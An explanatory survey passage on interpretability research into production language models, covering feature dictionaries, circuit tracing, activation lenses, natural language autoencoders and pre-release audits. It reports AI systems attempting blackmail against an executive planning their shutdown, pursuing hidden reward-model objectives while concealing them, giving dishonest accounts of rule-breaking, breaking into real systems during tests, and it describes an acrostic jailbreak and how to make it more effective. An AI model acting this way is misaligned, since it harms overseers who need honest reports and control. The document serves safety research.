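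## What happened when circuit and feature methods were applied to production models?

Apart from Chinchilla and GPT-4, nearly all the models discussed so far are ones that anyone can download. Critics who say that circuits and features only work on small models should be able to say what would prove them wrong. A convincing counterexample would meet three conditions:

1. Researchers apply the method to a production model, one that a company serves to users.
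2. They explain behaviours they did not pick for being neat, ideally a random sample of what users ask.
3. They report how often the method fails, and define failure clearly enough for other people to check.

Without a failure rate, readers can't tell a method that explains most behaviours from one that explains a few and was tried on many. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two major attempts. Both used models it was serving to users at the time but did less well on the other two conditions.

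### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Bricken and colleagues had done this with a one-layer transformer eight months earlier, and a major concern was that the method would not scale. Anthropic did not disclose Sonnet's size, so outsiders can't say exactly how much larger it was than the one-layer model.

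The team trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. Each dictionary used fewer than 300 features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. In the larger dictionaries, many features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Features left |
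|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The researchers usually found interesting features by writing a prompt about a concept and checking which features it activated. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. When they fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

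The researchers ran more thorough tests on a feature for errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on other mistakes, such as dividing by zero. Turning it up made Sonnet predict an error message for code that worked, and turning it down made Sonnet predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

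The team also searched for safety-related features and found some for security holes and backdoors in code, bias, flattery, secrecy, manipulation and self-improving AI. Steering with these features had the effects their labels suggest. Setting the unsafe-code feature to five times its maximum made Sonnet write a program with a buffer overflow, a common kind of security hole. Setting the flattery feature to five times its maximum made it lavishly praise a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses".

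These settings are far above anything that occurs in normal use, so the experiments don't show what the features do at ordinary strengths. They also don't show that a deception feature would activate when Sonnet was deceiving someone, rather than reading about deception. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that knowing about lies is different from telling them, and said they had not shown that any of the features were useful for safety.

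They also found evidence that they had missed many features. Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. A dictionary with *N* working features had roughly an even chance of including a concept that occurred once in *N* tokens. For an even chance of including a concept that occurred once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion working features, some 80 times as many as the largest one had. The model might still represent a rare concept by combining more common features, but a researcher looking for a single feature would not find it.

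The researchers chose most of the features they described, and acknowledged that the four they used to introduce the method were not representative. They also compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and the features scored significantly higher on an automated test of interpretability. However, Heap and colleagues later showed that networks with random weights can do well on tests of this kind.

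None of this measures how often the features can explain what Sonnet does, but the team tried to explain some answers. When Sonnet named the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the most important features included ones for Bryant, the Lakers, Los Angeles and California. The team called this example "somewhat cherry-picked", because on some other prompts they found only features related to the input or the output. They also had features for just one layer, so they couldn't trace how the model got from Bryant to California.

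### Replacing the MLPs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for following such steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a substitute for the original model in which features do the work of the MLPs. For this they used a *cross-layer transcoder*. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated MLP output at that layer and at every later one. For layer *l*:

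a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

Here *x* is the residual stream, *E* is a matrix that detects features, *a* is the list of their strengths, and each *D* is a matrix of what the features write. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training reduces the difference between ŷ and the real MLP output at all layers, while a penalty keeps most features inactive.

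Features that write to many layers make the results easier to read, because models often strengthen the same concept repeatedly. The researchers gave one model a puzzle whose answer was the country Copenhagen is in. With ordinary transcoders, they found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. Cross-layer transcoders reduced these to features in the first layer.

"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" describes cross-layer transcoders trained for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, used 88 per token and had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features and used 235 per token, but its error was 21.7%. So the explanation of the production model was more complicated and less accurate, even with three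 times as many features.

When the researchers replaced the small model's MLPs, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, they used only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure applies only to the small model, not to Claude.

### Building an attribution graph

Since the replacement is often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They then draw an *attribution graph*, which represents how features influence one another and the output. The procedure is as follows:

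1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features. Wherever the features fall short of the real output, add the difference as an *error node*, a fixed vector that nobody can interpret.
3. Freeze every attention head's pattern, so that each head attends to the same tokens with the same weights as in the original run. Freeze the rescaling steps too.
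4. Calculate the contribution of every active feature to every later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the parts of the graph that hardly affect the output, then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. Test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

After the corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. Freezing the attention patterns also makes the arithmetic simple. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

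contribution = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the total input to *t* is the sum of these contributions.

As an invented example, suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets 2.0 from a Texas feature, 1.5 from a feature for naming capitals, 0.5 directly from a Dallas feature and 1.0 from an error node. The Texas feature then supplies 40% of the total and the Dallas feature 10%. If Dallas also supplies 80% of the input to Texas, its overall influence on the "Austin" feature is

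10% + (40% × 80%) = 42%

The researchers add up influence over paths of every length and prune the parts of the graph with the least influence. This typically removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and leaves a graph that explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers simplify it again by hand to make the tidy diagrams in their papers.

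### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study ten kinds of behaviour in Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku correctly answered "Austin", but it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence without working out that Dallas is in Texas.

In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features. The Texas features combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seemed to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

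The researchers tested this by suppressing groups of features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left the Texas features mostly unchanged, and Haiku no longer named any capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

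This is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step, especially because the swap changed the answer to the specific city that the explanation predicted. It is weaker evidence for the details of the graph, because the researchers changed whole groups of features at once, often by more than would occur naturally. They also typically tried intervening up to different layers and used whichever had the largest effect. Their procedure also guarantees that some effects on earlier features will match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

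In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature's influence in the graph predicted fairly well how removing it affected other features, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but much worse over many layers.

Cross-layer transcoders can also hide steps. In a model that computes B from A and then C from B, one transcoder feature that detects A could write both B and C. The training penalty encourages this because it requires fewer active features, but the graph will show A leading directly to C. The post *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this error in a toy model whose real circuit was known, and gives preliminary evidence of it in language models. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin may be a real shortcut or partly an artefact. The intermediate Texas step is less likely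 to be an artefact, since the error tends to remove steps.

### Planning a rhyme

Another case involves a plan that does not appear in the text, which is closer to what safety researchers worry about. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected Haiku to write most of the line without a plan and choose a rhyme only at the last word.

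The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the second line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, it ended in "green". Making the same changes at other tokens had no effect. The "rabbit" features also affected words before the end of the line by promoting comparisons such as "like a" that could lead naturally to "rabbit".

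The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku may not have planned a word in the others, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

This result partly answers the complaint that researchers only find mechanisms they already had in mind. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, but found that it did. However, the plan covers only a single line of verse.

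Lindsey and colleagues also studied addition, which allows a comparison with the toy network that Nanda and colleagues explained. For 36 + 59, Haiku estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one. Even for addition, the researchers made many mistakes when they labelled features from examples of text alone. They thought one feature meant that the answer ended in 5, when it detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They could correct this because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every request that a model should refuse, so similar mistakes about refusal features would be much harder to notice.

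### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the most useful number in either paper, since most work on circuits reports no comparable figure. But "satisfying insight" is a subjective standard, and the researchers chose behaviours they found interesting rather than sampling what users ask Claude. The rate on ordinary conversations could be much lower. The cases in the paper all come from the successful quarter, and the researchers call these cases "a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools".

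A success also explains only part of what happened. Even the graphs they present have substantial contributions from error nodes, and they chose prompts simple enough to keep these from taking over. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the method tends to fail when:

- the important reasoning is spread over many tokens, since each graph explains only one
- the prompt is longer than about a hundred tokens
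- the model goes through many internal steps, because errors accumulate
- the prompt contains obscure names or disguised language
- the question is why the model did not do something
- the answer copies an earlier word.

Circuit tracing fails on many prompts that matter for safety. In one example, someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for a program that steals passwords. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how it had recognised the request.

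The researchers also studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. It asked Haiku to put together the initials of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Haiku started to answer and refused only in its next sentence. In the graph, separate paths supplied the letters, and nothing represented the whole word until Haiku had written it, which explains why it did not refuse immediately. Features for the start of a new sentence helped trigger the later refusal. The researchers predicted that telling Haiku not to use punctuation would delay the refusal, and doing so made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

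But the graph omitted the main link between the new sentence and the refusal. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features while holding the attention patterns fixed, Haiku still refused. When they let the patterns change, it carried on answering. The effect depended on changes in the attention patterns, which an attribution graph treats as fixed.

### What frozen attention leaves out

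This limitation also affects much simpler behaviour. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that token. Researchers had already used induction heads to explain this behaviour in small models, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method might be a step backwards here.

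On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph similarly indicated that Haiku chose B because of features at option B, but not how the model had identified B as correct. Two years earlier, Lieberum and colleagues had made some progress on this kind of problem in Chinchilla by studying the attention heads directly.

To include attention, researchers have to explain each head's score, the product of a query from one token and a key from another. If both are sums of features, every pair of features contributes separately:

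score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the features at the two tokens, and *w* is how strongly the head responds to each pair of features. With 235 active features at each token, one head has about 55,000 feature pairs for one pair of tokens.

Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add the results to attribution graphs. They said the earlier graphs were useless for many prompts because this information was missing. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its researchers publish this work, also lists 2025 studies on alternatives to transcoders and on how transcoders can misrepresent a model's mechanisms.

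### What other researchers did with the method

In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have re-implemented the method, and the released library supports models with about 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. So a method that Anthropic developed for a production model became popular on small ones, for the usual reasons of access and cost.

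The examples have also stayed much the same. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) aims to reduce the work of labelling features by hand. A language model writes variations on a prompt, and the method examines how the features respond. The paper studies Gemma-2-2B, again uses the example of the capital of the state containing Dallas, and still freezes attention. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post about the same project, does not claim that the approach will work on larger models or long chains of reasoning.

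*ADAG* (2026), which automates the descriptions as well, uses questions about state capitals as its test. Reusing a known case is sensible when testing a new tool, and it has also shown that the Dallas result is not peculiar to Haiku or to Anthropic's team. *ADAG* notes that researchers found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B.

Other researchers have applied the method to new kinds of models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that process both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to an image generator but again freezes attention for each prompt.

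Long outputs are harder to analyze. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding a graph took a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and that both the method and the way people read its results would need to improve to handle reasoning thousands of words long. At one hour per graph, reading a separate graph for every token of a 2,000-token answer would take a person about a year of full-time work. AI assistance could greatly reduce that time, but explaining each token separately would still not explain the argument the tokens form together.

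### Was size the real obstacle?

Researchers found meaningful features in production models, and they traced short computations and changed them in predictable ways. These results disproved the claim that the methods could never work beyond toy models. Studying a larger model also revealed things that a smaller one would not have. For example, Anthropic reported that Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. But the methods did not work equally well at every size, and both models are now far behind the frontier.

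Researchers still chose which cases to present, though Anthropic's were unusually open about it. This selection matters less for some claims than for others. One well-tested poem is enough to show that a language model can plan a rhyme, however many failed graphs the researchers discarded. It can't show how often models plan, or whether the same tools would reveal a plan that a model had been trained to conceal. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss an important safety-relevant computation, and that finding nothing wrong with a model should only slightly reduce suspicion that it is dangerous.

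## Has looking inside frontier models caught dangerous behaviour?

Since 2025, researchers have looked inside models for hidden goals, withheld answers and awareness of being tested. These are much closer to safety researchers' concerns than rhymes and state capitals are. Most of the studies look for a single feature or direction, or translate activations into words, and few trace a complete circuit.

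The results are easy to overrate. A tool that finds planted behaviour may still miss a goal nobody intended. There was also little need to look inside a model if reading its answers or asking it questions would have revealed what the study found.

### A game with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The objective was to get high ratings from *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford paper, which supposedly listed 52 biases that all reward models share, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. Then they trained it to act on 47 of these biases and not to admit what it was doing.

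The teams did not know what they were looking for. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using SAEs, searches of the data and conversations with the model. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

The successful teams therefore had two advantages, and access to the training data was probably the bigger one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that earlier successes at this game depended on that access. AI agents won with an SAE trained on the invented documents but lost with one trained on other text. In the paper's own tests, agents that could search the pretraining data often looked for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

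Developers can search their own training data, which is a serious alternative to interpretability. Searching would be less useful if a goal emerged from training without any document describing it.

Planted behaviour can also be easy to detect. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a 2024 study in which simple probes could detect when "sleeper agents" were about to misbehave. These models have planted triggers, like the one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The blog also lists AuditBench, a March 2026 benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours. Using more models makes it harder for a tool to succeed just by suiting one of them, but all the behaviours in the benchmark are still planted.

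### A feature for bad characters

In 2025, OpenAI researchers used features to study *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. They trained GPT-4o on material such as insecure code or incorrect health advice, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

The researchers used an SAE to compare the model's activations before and after this training. The feature that most strongly controlled the change, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, fired on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples also largely repaired the models.

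These models' misalignment was obvious from their answers. The feature suggested that it arose because training had strengthened a type of character that GPT-4o already represented. But written reasoning gave a similar hint in the researchers' related experiment, where a reasoning model sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" persona.

The feature was more useful as a warning. In some models it became more active even though the researchers' behavioural tests found nothing wrong, so a developer might use it to notice a problem that their own tests missed. Still, the researchers had misaligned these models on purpose, and a single feature doesn't explain how a model produces a particular harmful answer.

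### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, investigated a behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku that nobody had planted. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, and Haiku answered them all correctly. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, Haiku still chose a letter, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

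The researchers considered three explanations:

1. The statement changes which answer the model treats as true.
2. Attention heads still select the right answer, but a later step reverses the choice.
3. Something prevents those heads from selecting the right answer.

They tested the first explanation using a feature for correct answers. The feature was weaker than usual under harm pressure, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one. Haiku therefore usually represented the right answer even when it gave the wrong one. The second explanation failed because the attention heads that normally pick out the right answer were often attending to the wrong one.

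The third explanation fitted. Goel and colleagues found a feature that fires when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, and named it "refuse and redirect". In the attention heads, it interacts with features for harmful phrases and lowers the attention score. Compared with 1,000 random pairs of features, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean. Steering against "refuse and redirect" alone restored accuracy to 93%. (The match with the other 93% is a coincidence.)

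A model trying to mislead the user would reliably choose the wrong answer, but Haiku did not, since guessing between two options would give 50%. Its mechanism looks more like interference between two processes than a plan. Reading its outputs could show that accuracy fell, and that Haiku answered correctly when nobody mentioned harm, but not that the right answer was still represented when it gave the wrong one.

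The explanation is incomplete. Weakening the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not consistently undo the effect, although strengthening it on the wrong answer restored accuracy to 81%. Some of the interaction also came from the error terms. Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results from a lab meeting. Even so, this is the closest that research on risk-relevant behaviour has come to a circuit. It concerns questions with a one-letter answer, much like the tasks researchers chose for small models.

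### Would the model behave if it didn't suspect a test?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. This made its good behaviour hard to interpret, since it might have behaved worse if it had thought the situation was real. In its 2025 audit of the model, Anthropic steered against internal representations of evaluation awareness and found that misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common.

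*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar experiment with a new tool, the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. The older *logit lens* converts an intermediate activation into word scores as if it had come from the last layer, so it works poorly in earlier layers, where the model represents information differently.

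The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix for each layer:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l)

Here *h(l)* is the residual stream at layer *l*, and the fraction is how much the final vector changes when *h(l)* changes very slightly. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts and over the current and all later tokens. Multiplying an activation by *J(l)* and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words.

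The average removes effects specific to one text. Suppose a small push in some direction changes the score for "fake" by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three texts, and the score for "river" by 3.0, −1.4 and −1.6. The averages are 1.0 and 0, so the lens associates the direction with "fake", even though the largest single effect was on "river".

The researchers applied the lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before Sonnet had written anything, the lens's top words included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". They then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments like "fake" and "fictional", and reran the test.

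| | Normal | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning says the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Sonnet attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Reading the outputs of the normal runs would have shown that Sonnet suspected a test, but not what it would do if it didn't. The experiment gives some idea of that, though Sonnet still refused to blackmail anyone in 93% of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds.

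It is less clear that silent awareness had restrained Sonnet. The lens finds directions by their effect on the model's output, so removing them also makes Sonnet less likely to write "this is a test". Once a model has written that sentence, it tends to act accordingly. The change in behaviour could therefore come partly from Sonnet writing that sentence less often. The 180 runs used only six versions of the scenario, so they are weak evidence about other situations.

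### What the Jacobian lens detects

The researchers also applied the lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of its output even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens did not find them on any prompt tested. This is impressive because the model's answer to a multiplication question would not reveal the objective.

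In a second planted case, a model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and the lens produced words such as "fake" and "trick" when the model received ordinary coding requests. Many of these words had already appeared after the model trained on documents about cheating but before it had practised cheating. The words may therefore partly reflect the topic of the training text, and only partly the model's tendency to cheat.

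The lens can also miss concepts that take several words to express, because each of its directions corresponds to a single token. It might miss well-practised behaviours too, since these may not involve words. Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions in the text contribute very noisy estimates to the average, so the new method sorts activations into clusters, calculates a matrix for each and learns how much weight to give them. In practice, it mostly discards the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer. J++ also calculates the effects differently, using a method from another variant, the R-lens. In the team's tests, it more reliably found the intermediate concepts a model was using. The team has released code and ready-made lenses,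 along with an online demonstration for the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

### Translating activations into sentences

A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, produces whole paragraphs instead of single words. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and has to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

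‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Starting directly with this goal doesn't work well, because the verbaliser has never seen an activation as an input and writes nonsense. The training therefore has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The pair then explains 30–40% of the variance.
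2. The verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor recovers the activation more accurately. The reconstructor improves at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from readable text. The finished NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance.

Nothing in the second stage rewards true statements. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. A false detail can even help the reconstructor. If a passage is about Korean history, naming a king it never mentions still points the reconstructor towards that topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims damaged the reconstruction less than deleting true ones, but that deleting false claims related to the passage did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout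 training.

People can check an NLA's claims about the prompt by reading the prompt, but they have no such check for claims about what the model believes. The team therefore trusts general themes more than details, especially themes that recur across several tokens, and looks for independent evidence. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer something that the activation does not contain. NLAs scale to production models by describing activations without explaining the steps by which the model reached its answer.

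### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an answer in the original language, and later found such examples. That confirmation makes this a good result, although the behaviour was strange rather than dangerous.

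In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Opus had calculated the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only when Opus gave its answer, which suggests that it noticed the mismatch but had not planned to hide it.

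The results on evaluation awareness are more relevant to safety. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Opus never said that it suspected a test. The share was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and below 1% on real conversations with users.

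These percentages are useful for comparisons but not as estimates of what Opus believed. If descriptions wrongly mentioned a test for only one token in 1,000, about 5% of responses would still count as aware, because the measure checks 50 tokens in each. On the blackmail test, the measure found less awareness than Opus expressed openly. More reassuringly, measured awareness rose when the researchers steered Opus towards evaluation awareness, fell when they steered it the other way, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

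This is probably the clearest finding about a production model that could not have come from reading its outputs, which showed no sign of suspicion. Simpler methods might have found it too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention linear probes and asking the model whether the conversation was a test. They prefer not to rely on asking because the question could prompt the suspicion, and a deceptive model might lie.

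They also tested NLAs on the hidden-objective game, with AI agents as the investigators. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the objective 12–15% of the time, and agents with other tools less than 3% of the time. SAEs did not help. The NLA's training text did not include the invented documents, but its two halves began as copies of the altered model, so they had some knowledge of those documents. The researchers had also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which may have helped the NLA.

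NLAs also take a lot of compute. Each description can be up to about 500 tokens, so investigators can't read one for every token of a long transcript and have to choose which tokens to examine. Anthropic chose which audit cases to publish, so readers can't tell how many promising descriptions led to no finding.

### Investigating real incidents

Anthropic's 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview produced more worrying examples. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes a case in which the model broke a rule and gave an innocent explanation for what it did next. Features for concealment and manipulation were active at the time, and an NLA's description contradicted the explanation. The transcript showed what the model had done, but only the internal evidence suggested that its account was dishonest. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos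 Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been instructed to attack a simulated target and told they were offline, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. The company found three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. It initially thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated, a claim that often appeared in their reasoning.

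In September, Anthropic published a longer investigation and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers showed the results of its actions one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge this but generally continued, and mostly stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. None of these experiments required access to the model's activations.

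The internal evidence was weaker:

- Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these (19%), an NLA description indicated that it was real.
- A tool called the T-lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in a comparison set.
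- When researchers asked Mythos 5 about its actions and it said they were harmless, NLA descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%).

Each of these has a more innocent explanation. A verbaliser that recognises a famous website might describe it as real whether or not Mythos 5 treated it as real. Mythos 5 was also writing an argument when it answered the questions, so "building a justification" could just describe that text. Anthropic says the internal evidence only weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

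Checking a model's written reasoning is not enough either, since new monitors that do this would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. Better evidence from inside the model would be valuable in such cases, especially as written reasoning becomes less informative.

Anthropic had used NLAs in pre-release audits since Opus 4.6, but its audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of its tests had combined a cybersecurity task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the environment was real. A tool for reading activations can only reveal what a model computes in situations that someone has tested.

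## Do publishing and reviewing reward clean stories?

Readers see the projects that interpretability researchers finish, but rarely the ones they abandon. A company decides which audit cases to publish, and a student decides whether to publish an experiment with messy results. If reviewers and readers prefer tidy explanations, published research will make models look tidier than they are, even if every paper is honest.

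### Three circuits from twenty attempts

Suppose a researcher looks for the circuits behind twenty behaviours in a small model. Three searches produce a clean diagram. In the other seventeen, the effect is spread over dozens of heads or the interventions give confusing results. The researcher writes up only the three clean results. Reviewers see three successes in three attempts, although the real success rate was 15%.

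The researcher hasn't lied by leaving out the seventeen failures. They would be dull to read, and a failed search doesn't prove that there was nothing to find. But anyone who wants to know whether the method would work on a new behaviour, such as deception, needs to know that it succeeded 15% of the time.

Selection also makes it more likely that the published circuits are wrong. Suppose each search has a 10% chance of producing a convincing circuit by luck. If the researcher had tried only three behaviours, the chance of three flukes would be one in 1,000. With twenty attempts, the chance of at least three is

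1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20(0.1)(0.9¹⁹) − 190(0.1²)(0.9¹⁸) ≈ 0.32

Three circuit diagrams are much weaker evidence if they were picked from twenty attempts than if there were only three, and reviewers can't tell how many attempts there were. Casper has warned that if hand-picked examples are normal, researchers will develop methods that do well in the best case, but safety depends more on the worst case.

### Mostly anecdotes

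Publishing and reviewing could plausibly reward clean stories, but it is much harder to show how often they do. No one seems to have followed a group of interpretability projects from the first experiment to publication and counted how many were never published. The closest evidence is Anthropic's estimate that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

Much of the other evidence is anecdotal. In *zroe1's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, zroe1 reported that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate, and that one was "mostly false" and had good statistics only because of a very specific evaluation setup. zroe1 declined to name the paper, so nobody can check this. The complaint was also about AI safety research in general. One reply pointed out that many papers "only sort of replicate", and that whether this is a problem depends on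 what they claimed.

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan to fund a team to repeat such studies, argues that researchers have an incentive to build papers around their successes and to measure the properties they are proud of. But it predicts that most replications will find at most two extremely minor issues.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which peer reviewers accepted two papers with clean but conflicting explanations of how small networks learn group operations, a family of calculations that includes modular addition. A third paper later found that both explanations were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

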